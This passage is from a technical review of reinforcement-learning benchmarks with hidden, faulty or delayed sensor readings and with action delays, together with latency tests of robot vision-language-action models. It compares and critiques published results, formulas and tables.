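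Scores also depended heavily on the learning algorithm. On cart-pole balancing with full sensors, REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, averaged 4,694, ahead of the 3,986 of truncated natural policy gradient (TNPG), a related method with more careful updates. With hidden velocities and recurrent policies, REINFORCE fell to 421 and TNPG to 945. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, scored 68, below the 77 of a random policy. Duan and colleagues attribute the wider gap between REINFORCE and TNPG to the sensitivity of recurrent policies, since a small change in the network can change their behaviour a lot. A low score on a masked task can therefore reflect a training problem even when the missing information is easy to recover. They also state that recurrent policies can find better solutions than memoryless ones on these tasks, but they report no memoryless scores for the tasks, so the size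 of the advantage is unknown.

The noisy tasks add errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the observations. That is large for cart-pole balancing, where an episode ends once the pole leans more than 0.2 radians, but TNPG still averaged 916 out of about 1,000 on this task. Since every noisy task also delays actions by three steps, the scores don't separate the effect of noise from that of delay.

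In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone introduced flickering Atari, in which the whole screen goes blank at random on half of the steps. They modified DQN, a game-playing network that receives the last four frames as a stack, by replacing one layer with an LSTM and supplying one frame at a time. According to Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' summary, the recurrent agent matched DQN on fully observable games and lost less performance when evaluated with partial observations. During learning, recurrence was an alternative to the frame stack but brought no clear gain. Its advantage appeared when observations became worse than those in training, a condition that few later sensor benchmarks test.

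MuJoCo is a physics simulator that many control benchmarks use. Masked MuJoCo tasks permanently hide either the positions or the velocities of simulated walking robots. Han and colleagues tested a specialised memory method on masked control tasks in 2020. In 2022, Ni and colleagues found that ordinary recurrent agents with carefully chosen architectures and training settings were a strong baseline for such methods. This weakens earlier claims for specialised methods, because a method looks better compared with a poorly tuned recurrent agent.

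Tao and colleagues later noted that many tasks that remove or corrupt sensors need only a few steps of memory. Recurrent agents also sometimes outscore agents that see the full state, so a score on a masked task reflects more than how well an agent recovers hidden information. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues objected that permanent masking is too simple to represent real sensor failures, which come and go and often affect related sensors together.

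### The Real-World RL suite

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presents a suite, built on an existing set of simulated control tasks, that has temporary faults as a main feature. The paper lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems, and the suite implements eight of them with adjustable severity. The experiments cover four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Observations range from 5 values for the cart to 78 for the four-legged robot.

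They trained two algorithms on each task. D4PG learns to estimate the value of actions and adjusts a deterministic policy to increase that estimate. DMPO samples actions and trains the policy on them, giving more weight to those with high estimated value. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, with five random seeds per setting, and the score was the mean return over the last 100 training episodes.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore scored the agents under the same faults the agents had trained with. They chose this setup because a real system usually has no separate environment for training. Their results show how well an algorithm learns with faulty sensors, but not how a trained agent reacts to a new fault.

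In the suite, a dropped sensor outputs a default value for a set number of steps, and a stuck sensor repeats its last value. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied the probability and length of these faults and reported that both types significantly degraded final performance. They also added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to observations and, in a related experiment, added extra sensors that output only noise. With the extra sensors, both algorithms still reached their best performance on every task except the humanoid, though they learned slightly more slowly in some cases. An agent can ignore these extra sensors without losing information, which isn't true of a useful sensor with noisy readings.

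They then combined the faults at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the sensor settings and D4PG's mean returns. Stuck and dropped faults have the same settings. The last sensor column gives the share of time a sensor spends in each type of fault, assuming it must recover before the fault can recur.

| Level | Noise (standard deviation) | Fault probability and length | Share of time in fault | Cart-pole | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
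|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0 | none | 0 | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 1%, 1 step | about 1% | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 5%, 5 steps | about 20% | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 1.0 | 10%, 10 steps | about 50% | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

The steep fall at the easy level is striking because, according to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the algorithms stayed close to their best performance when they met each easy fault alone. But the fall can't be attributed to the sensors, because every level also includes delays, repeated actions, noise on the actions, superfluous sensors and changes to the robot's physical properties. Some of these, such as noise and delay, make one another worse.

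The sensor experiments compare two learning algorithms, so they provide no evidence about memory. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that recurrent models could help with faulty sensors, and describe their agents as naive learners not designed for these challenges.

### Sensors that fail in groups

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues did compare memory models, in experiments that accompany their bound on the cost of sensor failure. The experiments divide the sensors into three groups, and a reading reaches the agent only if both the sensor and its group are working. At each step, a working sensor fails with a probability of 1% and a failed one recovers with a probability of 90%. For groups, the probabilities are 55% and 90%. The share of time that a sensor's reading gets through is therefore

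$$\frac{0.9}{0.01+0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.55+0.9} \approx 0.989 \times 0.621 \approx 0.61.$$

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues say this setting has an effective recovery rate of 60%, but their formula for that rate gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The 60% figure fits the share of time that a reading is available.

The experiments are supposed to test persistent failures, but with a 90% chance of recovery at each step, outages last only about 1.1 steps on average. If failures were equally common but independent from step to step, outages would average 1.6 steps. A sensor group that has just failed is twice as likely to work at the next step as one that is working now, which has only a 45% chance of continuing to work. Other probabilities could make the same process produce long outages. In this setting, a given group works in at least one of any two successive steps 96% of the time, so a policy that received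 just the last two observations would seldom lack a recent reading, but no such policy is among the models tested.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained agents to control four simulated MuJoCo robots that run, hop or walk: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. All agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each policy update, for one million steps and with eight random seeds. They refer to eight agents but name seven. One is a memoryless multilayer perceptron (MLP). Three are recurrent or state-space models (a GRU, an LRU and LinOSS), and three use attention (a plain transformer, the Gated Transformer-XL and UniTS, a transformer for time series). They trained one set of agents with full sensors and another with the failure process running throughout.

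In the plots of returns, the MLP often did best with full sensors, as expected when the current observation contains nearly the whole state, though the plain transformer led on HalfCheetah. Sensor failures reduced every model's returns. The MLP lost most on average, especially on Hopper and Walker2d. The GRU, the two state-space models and the Gated Transformer-XL beat it in only a few settings and by small margins, and more often had a larger share of very poor episodes than the MLP. The plain transformer had the highest median return on all four robots. UniTS did poorly throughout, and most memory models gained little on Ant, the robot with the most sensors.

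Vogt-Lowell and colleagues attribute the transformer's success to attention, which lets it use the available past readings directly and skip the gaps, whereas a recurrent model has to pass every incomplete observation through its memory. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiments don't rule out others. The transformer had two layers and trained with a technique that randomly switches off internal units, which might teach a network to tolerate missing inputs. The GRU and the state-space models had four layers and trained without it. UniTS also trained with the technique but failed, so the technique can't be the whole explanation.

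A more serious concern is that all models shared one set of PPO settings, taken from a software library's defaults. Given Ni and colleagues' finding on masked tasks, the recurrent models would need to be tested with settings chosen for them before concluding that recurrence handles missing sensors badly. The short outages also give the transformer little opportunity to show its main strength, direct access to distant observations. The results support little beyond favouring a plain transformer over the other models, as configured, for short gaps on these four robots.

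The agents also didn't have to detect faults, because they were given information about failures that a real system may not have. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues add a list of failed sensors to each observation so that the policy can tell a missing value from a true zero. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) makes a similar assumption in one test, where the system has already detected the malfunction and the agent has to navigate with the remaining sensors. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) addresses the harder case, in which the failed sensors must first be identified. In simulated driving tasks with up to five failing sensors, its method identifies the failed ones during operation and shuts them off.

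Every agent in the failure experiments trained with failures, so all of them, including the MLP, could learn to depend less on any one sensor, which can help even without memory. In the 2017 navigation work, randomly dropping whole sensors during training reduced the policy's dependence on particular sensors and sped up learning. Because the MLP could learn this too, the benefit isn't counted as an effect of memory in the comparison by Vogt-Lowell and colleagues.

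### Separating the memory from the policy

Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) favour training robots to tolerate missing sensors. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, they note that others have instead tried to reconstruct missing readings from past ones or to adapt the policy during deployment. In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) propose a system that uses reconstruction to train a memory before the policy learns from reward.

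MEMBOT controls a simulated robot arm. At each step, there is a fixed probability that the whole observation is replaced with zeros. The memory model, an LSTM or a simple state-space model, first trains on expert demonstrations from several tasks, where its summary of the past is used to predict both the expert's action and the observation. It then trains together with a policy on each new task for 100,000 steps, using SAC. The memory and policy both keep changing in this second phase, so the separate training mainly sets the memory's starting weights.

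Noronha and Liang report success rates on three tasks they held out from the first phase, with three random seeds and 100 test episodes for each. The table shows the rates when all, 80% or 50% of observations are available.

| Task | Policy | 100% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | State-space memory | 95.0% | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| | LSTM memory | 51.2% | 27.3% | 4.6% |
| | No memory | 46.2% | 23.6% | 1.0% |
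| Press a handle | State-space memory | 82.0% | 62.0% | 7.0% |
| | LSTM memory | 47.9% | 28.1% | 3.2% |
| | No memory | 39.3% | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Close a drawer | State-space memory | 54.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| | LSTM memory | 72.1% | 71.5% | 65.8% |
| | No memory | 63.5% | 54.5% | 37.3% |

With half of the observations missing, the abstract's claim that MEMBOT keeps up to 80% of its peak performance holds only for the drawer task. There, the LSTM version keeps 91% and the state-space version improves. On the other two tasks, the state-space version keeps less than 10% of its peak.

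Much of the state-space version's advantage was present even with no observations missing. On the plate task, it succeeded twice as often as the memoryless policy when all observations were available, although Noronha and Liang describe the two as comparable in their text. With 80% of observations available, the state-space version kept 47% of its peak success rate on this task, and the memoryless policy kept 51%. Memory reduced the relative loss on the handle task, where the state-space version kept 76% and the memoryless policy 52%. On the drawer task, the LSTM version lost almost nothing at 80% availability, while the memoryless policy lost about a seventh of its success rate.

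Insufficient training seems a more likely cause of the poor results at 50% availability than a hard limit on what the agent could know. Noronha and Liang concede that 100,000 training steps may have produced suboptimal policies. If observations go missing independently, at least one of the last four is available 94% of the time, and an agent that stored it along with its own commands could often predict the position of a plate or handle fairly well. An LSTM trained on only the latest ten observations did about as well as one trained on the whole history, so distant events seem to matter little in these tasks.

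It is also unclear how much the test conditions differ from the training conditions. Noronha and Liang write that they varied the rate of missing observations during training, but they also list training at different rates as future work. The results could therefore measure learning under missing observations, coping with an unfamiliar rate, or both.

The results also don't show whether training the memory separately helps. Removing the reconstruction objective lowered the LSTM version's success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points, and in a few cases raised it slightly. The abstract mentions a comparison with simpler recurrent agents, but the results table includes only MEMBOT variants and memoryless policies. A fair test would add an LSTM of the same size that learned memory and policy together from the start, using the same demonstrations and number of training steps.

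## Experiments that delay observations or actions

A delay changes when readings reach the agent, or when the agent's commands reach the motors, without altering the readings themselves. An agent may score low under delay because the delay destroyed information, or only because the delayed task was hard to learn.

### How a benchmark delays a task

Most benchmarks create a delay by placing a queue between the policy and the simulator. With an action delay of three steps, the queue holds three commands. At each step the agent's newest command joins the back, and the simulator executes the one at the front. Separate queues can delay observations and rewards. The Real-World RL suite of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues has separate settings for action, observation and reward delays. It can also make the simulator repeat every action for several steps, which imitates a policy too slow to process every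 observation.

Random delays are harder to simulate faithfully than constant ones. Wikman and colleagues add up the time it takes for an observation to arrive, the policy to compute and the command to return, then round the total up to a whole number of steps. The agent learns this number only afterwards.

Random delays can also change the order in which observations arrive. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the observations from steps 1, 2 and 3 are delayed by two, three and one steps, so they arrive at steps 3, 5 and 4. At step 4 the agent has the observations from steps 1 and 3 but not the one from step 2. Lee and colleagues don't let an agent use an observation until it has used all earlier ones, so at step 4 it still acts on the observation from step 1. If each observation shows the full state, this rule wastes information, because the newest observation makes the others redundant.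 The rule also makes the effective delay longer than the delay distribution alone would.

If observations show only part of the state, late ones are still useful. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, give an example that amounts to tracking whether a lamp has flashed red an odd or even number of times. While one flash is missing, the agent's belief is 50–50. When the missing flash arrives, that belief doesn't help the agent work out the answer, because it doesn't contain the count of the other flashes. An agent that stores only its current belief can therefore lose information it would need to make use of a late observation, so it also has to keep some of the observations.

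### Delays in the Real-World RL suite

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG and DMPO, the two algorithms from their sensor experiments, with action or observation delays of 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 20 steps. They also tested reward delays of up to 100 steps. They trained and scored each agent under the same delay, so the results measure how well agents learn under delay.

Returns fell as the action or observation delay grew, and the two kinds of delay had similar effects, as theory predicts. With a three-step delay of either kind, the algorithms still performed close to their best. Delaying rewards lowered returns much less. On cart-pole and the two easier walking tasks, returns dropped clearly only when rewards came about 100 steps late. A late reward slows learning because the agent must work out which earlier action earned it, but the agent still sees the current state and its actions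 still take effect at once. The humanoid's performance, however, degraded quickly under long reward delays.

The suite's combined tasks combine delays with the sensor faults, noise and changes in the robot's body described earlier. The table shows the delay settings and DMPO's mean returns.

| Level | Action delay | Observation delay | Reward delay | Steps per action | Cart-pole | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
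|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stressors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 859 | 978 | 998 | 788 |
| Easy | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 464 | 474 | 568 | 1 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 20 | 2 | 156 | 65 | 180 | 1 |
| Hard | 9 | 9 | 40 | 3 | 138 | 63 | 145 | 1 |

D4PG did somewhat better than DMPO at the easy level, but its returns also collapsed at the medium level. Mild settings may have lowered returns so much in combination partly because observation and action delays add up. The easy combined task has a total delay of six steps, twice the delay in either easy test alone, and the hard combined task has 18.

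The robots also differ in how quickly they fail without a timely correction. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues made the simulator repeat actions, the four-legged robot coped better than the cart-pole and the walker, although its observations and actions have more dimensions. They attribute this to its stability, and consider the humanoid the least stable of the four. The four-legged robot is probably still upright when a late command arrives.

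### Four ways to act on late information

The simplest agent treats the latest observation as current. It needs no extra memory, but it cannot take pending commands into account.

Adding the pending commands to the policy's input removes this weakness when the delay is constant, but the agent then has to learn from a much larger input. Belief projection-based Q-learning (BPQL), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the problem by treating the policy and its critic differently. The critic is a second network that estimates $Q$, the expected return from an action. It is needed only in training, by which time the late observations have arrived, so it can use the true state. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, training moves the critic's estimate towards

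$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_{t+1}),$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the augmented state. The policy still needs it, but the critic's input no longer grows with the delay. The price is an approximation, because the critic gives the same value to two situations with the same present state and action, even if different pending commands will lead them apart. VDPO, another recent method, trains a delayed policy to imitate an expert that acts without delay. This requires an undelayed version of the task, which a simulator can provide but a physical machine usually can't.

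An agent can also use a learned model to predict the present state from the old observation and the commands sent since then. The simplest version predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so errors can accumulate. Lee and colleagues suggest this is one reason delayed-SAC, which works this way, has uneven results. Wikman and colleagues instead use a GRU to carry forward a summary of the distribution of possible states. They train it to assign high probability to the state that actually occurs. The policy then acts on this summary instead of a single predicted state.

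The method of Karamzade and colleagues also handles partial observability and observations that arrive out of order. It builds on Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model. If the agent at step 10 has every observation except the one from step 8, it starts from its stored belief for step 7, predicts step 8 from the learned dynamics alone, and then corrects its estimate with the observations from steps 9 and 10. If the missing observation arrives at step 11, the agent goes back to step 7 and repeats the calculation with that observation included. It needs to store observations only from the first gap onwards. The model trains on complete, ordered episodes, since all the late observations have arrived by the time it trains, while the policy trains on beliefs computed with the gaps.

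Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation (ACDA), Wikman and colleagues' algorithm for random action delays, fills in the table of commands described earlier without knowing which packets are still in transit. To fill the row for a delay of three steps, it assumes that its last three packets will also take three steps. It looks up the commands those packets would then deliver, runs its model forward through them, and chooses an action for the predicted distribution of states. The rest of the row contains commands for later steps, in case no new packet arrives. The assumption is exact if the delay is constant but fails when it suddenly changes.

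### Delay with and without noise

Most tests of these remedies use MuJoCo robots, whose simulated dynamics are deterministic, so delay need not lower the best achievable return. Wikman and colleagues contrast this with a game in which a coin is flipped at every step and the agent earns a point for naming the face. An agent that sees the coin always scores, but with a delay of one step it has to guess the next flip and scores half the time, however much it trains.

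They added normally distributed noise to every action to introduce randomness. They set its standard deviation as a percentage of the action's range, so 5% noise on an action between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.1. They then trained a separate BPQL agent for each combination of noise and constant delay. For a selection of these combinations, the table gives the best mean return reached during one million training steps.

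| Robot and noise | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps | 18 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 8,159 | 6,027 | 5,962 | 5,730 | 3,903 |
| HalfCheetah, 5% | 7,121 | 5,400 | 5,202 | 4,989 | 4,517 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 6,459 | 4,377 | 3,997 | 2,611 | 3,641 |
| HalfCheetah, 20% | 4,929 | 3,192 | 1,881 | 2,042 | 1,301 |
| Humanoid, none | 5,266 | 5,417 | 5,283 | 5,207 | 3,639 |
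| Humanoid, 2.5% | 5,292 | 5,462 | 5,393 | 1,692 | 740 |

Without noise, return on HalfCheetah dropped by 26% when the delay rose from three steps to six. The drop shows how much harder the task became to learn, and delay benchmarks in deterministic simulators mostly measure this added difficulty.

Long delays reduced return more when there was noise. As the delay grew from 3 to 18 steps, HalfCheetah's return fell by 30% without noise and by about 60% with 10% or 20% noise. The humanoid did equally well with and without slight noise at delays of up to 12 steps, but at 18 steps its return with noise had fallen by two thirds. A humanoid that stumbles at random needs prompt corrections, which would explain the sharp drop.

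The results are less consistent than Wikman and colleagues' summary suggests. With 5% noise, the level they chose for their main comparison, the return on HalfCheetah fell 30% as the delay grew from 3 to 18 steps, the same as with no noise. At 24 steps, the agent trained with 5% noise scored higher than the one trained without noise, whose results varied widely. Noise can also make learning harder by itself, and nobody knows the best achievable return on these noisy tasks. The extra loss with noise fits the theory that noise turns delay into missing information, but the experiment can't separate that cause from slower learning.

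### Scores under random delays

Wikman and colleagues compared the remedies on five MuJoCo robots with 5% action noise. The table gives results for two of the robots under three sources of delay: a simulated network that alternates between good and bad periods, a simulated queue whose delays fluctuate more, and delays recorded on a university library's Wi-Fi. SAC is the standard learning algorithm used in the sensor experiments. Each score is again the best mean return during one million steps of training, with the same kind of delay in training and evaluation.

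| Method | HalfCheetah, network | HalfCheetah, queue | HalfCheetah, Wi-Fi | Humanoid, network | Humanoid, queue | Humanoid, Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC on the stale observation | 2,064 | 21 | 3,325 | 862 | 921 | 955 |
| SAC with pending commands | 128 | 551 | 232 | 414 | 613 | 595 |
| Dreamer | 1,796 | 584 | 1,222 | 1,463 | 981 | 2,867 |
| BPQL | 4,320 | 4,661 | 3,209 | 585 | 5,435 | 939 |
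| VDPO | 3,144 | 3,832 | 4,159 | 417 | 721 | 1,008 |
| ACDA | 5,984 | 5,898 | 8,369 | 4,609 | 5,806 | 5,606 |

SAC with pending commands, BPQL and VDPO all make the delay constant by waiting for the assumed worst case. In principle, SAC with pending commands then has all the information it needs, yet it scored below SAC on stale observations in 8 of the 15 combinations of robot and delay. BPQL gets the same information with the same wait and outscored SAC with pending commands in all 15, so the difference must come from how the agents learn. Because the obstacle is learning to use the pending commands, comparing only plain SAC with and without them would wrongly suggest that remembering them is often useless or harmful.

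Always waiting as long as the maximum delay can also give lower scores than acting on a stale observation. On HalfCheetah with the Wi-Fi delays, SAC on stale observations scored slightly higher than BPQL, which can happen when most delays are short.

ACDA had the highest score in 14 of the 15 combinations and came second to BPQL in the other. Its lead shrinks when the waiting methods are set to assume a delay shorter than the worst case, so that some commands arrive late. In that comparison, which added a second simulated network and delays recorded in an office, ACDA was best in 15 of 25 combinations. Wikman and colleagues also ran ACDA's policy with a constant delay, and attribute the gains to ACDA's adaptation to the delay, not to its policy network. The recorded delays suit ACDA because its central assumption is that successive packets take similar times, and in the recordings they tend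 to.

Lee and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about waiting. In their tests, delays varied uniformly up to a maximum of 5, 10 or 20 steps, and a BPQL agent that always waited for the maximum outperformed every method they compared it with. It did about as well as BPQL with a constant delay of that length. But they used a different set of comparison methods, which did not include ACDA. Waiting also loses no information, in principle, in MuJoCo without added noise.

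Most of these experiments train and test agents under the same delay distribution. Karamzade and colleagues also changed the distribution after training. They report that an agent trained on a wide range of delays did significantly better when the test delays were shorter and only slightly worse when they were longer. This is evidence that an agent can cope with an unfamiliar delay distribution, at least if it was trained on a wide range of delays.

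### Robots that have to think before they move

In the experiments described so far, the designer chooses the delay. Inference latency instead depends on the size of the policy and the computer it runs on. This matters most for vision-language-action models, the large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists latencies for one such model, $\pi_{0.5}$, ranging from about 18 milliseconds on a fast data-centre chip to about 130 milliseconds on an older graphics card. It estimates that a connection to a distant cloud server would add another 200 milliseconds.

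Popular manipulation benchmarks can't show whether latency matters, because nothing in their scenes moves unless the robot moves it. In these scenes, latency slows the robot but seldom makes it fail. VLALagBench uses moving targets and varies the task type, target speed, latency, policy and execution mode (how the robot behaves while the model computes).

The four tasks are adapted from LIBERO, an existing benchmark. The robot arm has to drop a package into a moving basket, set a bowl down on a moving plate, pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet, or pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet. Each target follows a closed, roughly elliptical path at a constant speed between 0.001 metres per second, which is almost still, and 0.2. Latency ranges from 0 to 250 milliseconds in steps of 50. The robot executes 20 actions per second, so 50 milliseconds is one control step. Wen and colleagues ran 200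 trials for each condition.

In their main experiments, Wen and colleagues tested the public versions of $\pi_{0.5}$, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2 without further training. These models had learned by imitating demonstrations in static scenes, so their training included neither moving targets nor simulated latency. Unlike the suite experiments, this benchmark therefore measures how already trained policies perform under conditions outside their training. The runs with moving targets and no latency show how much of the difficulty comes from motion alone.

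### Committing to a block of actions

Each time one of these models runs, it predicts a block of future actions, called an action chunk. In the main experiments, $\pi_{0.5}$ and MolmoAct2 predict ten actions at a time and GR00T predicts 16. The robot normally executes only the first few before it switches to a new chunk. If it executes more of each chunk, the model runs less often, but the later actions rely on an older camera image. Even with no latency, if the robot executes five actions from each chunk, the image is on average two steps old when an action takes effect.

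In synchronous execution, the robot carries out five actions, then holds its position while the model computes the next block of actions. In asynchronous execution, the robot continues with the old block while the model computes. When the new block arrives, the robot skips the actions meant for time that has already passed. The lazy version starts each computation just early enough for the new block to be ready when the current five actions end. The continuous version starts a new computation as soon as the last one finishes. The modes compare as follows at a latency of 100 milliseconds, or two steps.

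| Execution | Computations per second | Pause per five actions | Average age of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 2.9 | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| Lazy asynchronous | 4 | none | 200 ms |
| Continuous asynchronous | 10 | none | 125 ms |

Synchronous and lazy execution have the same average image age at any latency, so a difference between their results is probably due mainly to the pauses. The advantage of continuous execution shrinks as latency grows. At 50 milliseconds, its images are on average one step old, which is fresher than in synchronous execution with no latency. At 250 milliseconds, lazy and continuous execution follow the same schedule.

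Skipping outdated actions keeps the plan aligned with the current time, but it doesn't predict how the target will move. The new block of actions is still based on an old image, and the robot's movements since then may differ from those assumed in the block.

### Where latency costs success

Latency hardly affected success when targets were almost motionless and execution was synchronous. At 250 milliseconds of latency, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 91% of basket trials and 94.5% of plate trials, compared with 93% and 93.5% without latency. When targets moved at 0.1 metres per second, 100 milliseconds of latency cut its success with the plate from 71.5% to 40.5% and its success in picking up the bowl from 86.5% to 74%.

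Wen and colleagues also report how many trials passed each stage of a task, pooled over all nine target speeds. Multiplying the pass rates for successive stages gives the approximate overall success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$.

| Task | No latency | 200 ms, synchronous | 200 ms, lazy | 200 ms, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop into basket | 74% | 56% | 68% | 69% |
| Set down on plate | 65% | 43% | 44% | 47% |
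| Pick up bowl | 80% | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Open drawer | 30% | 18% | 30% | 31% |

For the drawer, removing the pauses restored nearly all of the lost success. The arm learned from static scenes, so it moves at much the same speed however fast the target moves. Pauses lower its average speed. At 200 milliseconds, they slowed its approach to the basket by 34%, so the basket could move out of reach.

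Removing the pauses helped little on the plate and bowl tasks, where precise positioning matters more. The bowl must come to rest within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, while the basket's opening is 12.2 centimetres wide. A plate moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. A fresher image still helps if the latency is short enough. At 0.125 metres per second, continuous execution with 50 milliseconds of latency raised success on the plate task to 70%, from 51.5% with synchronous execution and no latency.

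Latency thus acts much like a faster target, and Wen and colleagues build a prediction formula on this resemblance. If $S_0(v)$ is the success rate at target speed $v$ without latency, they estimate the success rate under another configuration as $S_0(\lambda v)$, where

$$\lambda = 1 + a\,\frac{\bar{s}-\bar{s}_0}{\bar{s}_0} + b\,\frac{I}{H}.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average age of the image, $\bar{s}_0$ is that age under synchronous execution without latency, and $I/H$ is the number of paused steps per executed action. The fitted coefficients $a$ and $b$ measure sensitivity to old images and to pauses. For $\pi_{0.5}$ on the plate task, $a$ is 0.33 and $b$ is 0.32. With 100 milliseconds of latency and synchronous execution, the average image age doubles from two steps to four, and there are two paused steps for every five actions. This gives $\lambda \approx 1.46$, so a plate moving at 0.1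 metres per second is as hard a target as one moving at about 0.146 metres per second without latency.

At latencies not used to fit it, the formula's typical error was 5.7 percentage points for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. Even a perfect formula would have missed by about 4 points, because each success rate comes from a limited number of trials. The formula can help choose a configuration for a given computer. On the plate task at 0.075 metres per second, it correctly predicted that continuous execution would work best with a fast local server, where success reached 95%, and lazy execution with a distant cloud server, where the best configuration achieved only 41.5%.

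Asynchronous execution sometimes does worse than synchronous execution. At a latency of 250 milliseconds, it has to use the last five actions of each ten-action block, and $\pi_{0.5}$'s success with an almost motionless basket fell from 93% to 76%. Synchronous execution, which uses the first five actions, had no such drop. It also did better on some of the fastest targets. With the plate moving at 0.2 metres per second and the same latency, it succeeded in 19% of trials, against about 7% for the asynchronous modes.

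The time limit also favours synchronous execution. Wen and colleagues allow 600 actions per trial and extend the deadline for every pause. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, a synchronous trial can last 54 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for an asynchronous one. This keeps the number of actions equal, but it understates how much pausing would hinder a robot that has to finish by a fixed time.

### Other models, another simulator and a real arm

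The benefit of asynchronous execution depended strongly on the policy. On the basket task at 0.1 metres per second and 200 milliseconds, switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised success from 48.5% to 81.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 57% to 92% for MolmoAct2. For GR00T, success rose only from 30% to 32%.

All three models succeeded about 97% of the time on the original static layouts. Even without latency, though, GR00T's success fell to 52% with the basket and 56% with the plate when the almost motionless targets started elsewhere along their paths. Some of its fitted coefficients are also negative, which would mean that older images or more pauses made a task easier. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how latency alone affects performance.

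Motion can even make a task easier. MolmoAct2 succeeded in 74% of plate trials when the plate was almost still and in 100% when the plate moved at 0.025 metres per second. In the slower trials, the model tended to leave the bowl on the plate's rim and stop, whereas the faster plate dragged the bowl onto itself.

Wen and colleagues also tested DynamicVLA, a model trained on moving objects, in another simulator, Isaac Sim, and found that it was still sensitive to latency. Synchronous latency of 240 milliseconds again did no harm when the targets were nearly still, but it lowered the target speed at which success dropped to 50%. That speed fell from 0.21 to 0.13 metres per second for dropping a can into a box, and from 0.080 to 0.047 metres per second for picking up a can.

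But the check weakens the explanation by task type. Pauses did the most harm when DynamicVLA picked up a moving can, while old images did the most harm when $\pi_{0.5}$ picked up a moving bowl. Sensitivity therefore depends on how a policy moves as well as on what the task demands. Continuous execution also caused a new failure in which DynamicVLA often dropped the can too early. With a latency of 120 milliseconds and a nearly motionless box, it succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 99.5% under lazy execution.

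The physical test used MolmoAct2 on a small SO-101 arm, with latencies of 267, 367 and 467 milliseconds and a motor pulling the target in a straight line. With stationary targets, all five trials succeeded in every condition. When the target was a small bag moving at 0.02 metres per second, the arm picked it up in three of five trials at 267 milliseconds and in none at 467. At 267 milliseconds, the arm dropped the bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 metres per second in two of five trials with synchronous execution, four with lazy execution and all five with continuous execution.

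These results agree in direction with the simulations, but each condition had only five trials. If the condition made no difference, a split as uneven as three successes against none, or five against two, would occur by chance about one time in six.

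## Tasks that separate one kind of memory from another

In the cart-pole task with the lamp, an agent that balances well but finishes on the wrong side half the time has failed to use the lamp's signal, but several causes would produce the same score. The network may never have stored the signal, or it may have stored it and lost it by step 300. If the lamp changed during the episode, the agent may still be following the old signal. Or the network may have been able to hold the signal, but training never connected it to a bonus that came 500 steps later. To tell these failures apart, a designer has to vary the age of the signal, how often it changes and the delay before the reward separately. Many memory tasks vary several of these at once.

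### Memory length and credit-assignment length

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, gave separate definitions for how far back an agent must remember and how long it must wait for an action to pay off. A task's memory length is the number of recent steps that predict the next reward and the next observation as well as the whole history does. For the reward, this is the smallest $n$ for which

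$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid \text{last } n \text{ steps of } h,\ \text{action}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid \text{all of } h,\ \text{action}]$$

holds at every step and for every history $h$. The definition for the next observation is analogous, and the task's memory length is the larger of the two numbers. Ni and colleagues proved that an optimal policy never has to look back further than this, though it may need much less. If a walking task pays all its rewards as one sum at the end, that payment depends on the whole episode, yet the robot can still choose its best action from the current observation.

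Credit-assignment length is the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more than its alternatives. Writing $G_n(h,a)$ for the expected sum of the next $n$ rewards after action $a$, it is

$$c(h) = \min\{\,n : G_n(h, a^*) > G_n(h, a') \text{ for every worse action } a'\,\}.$$

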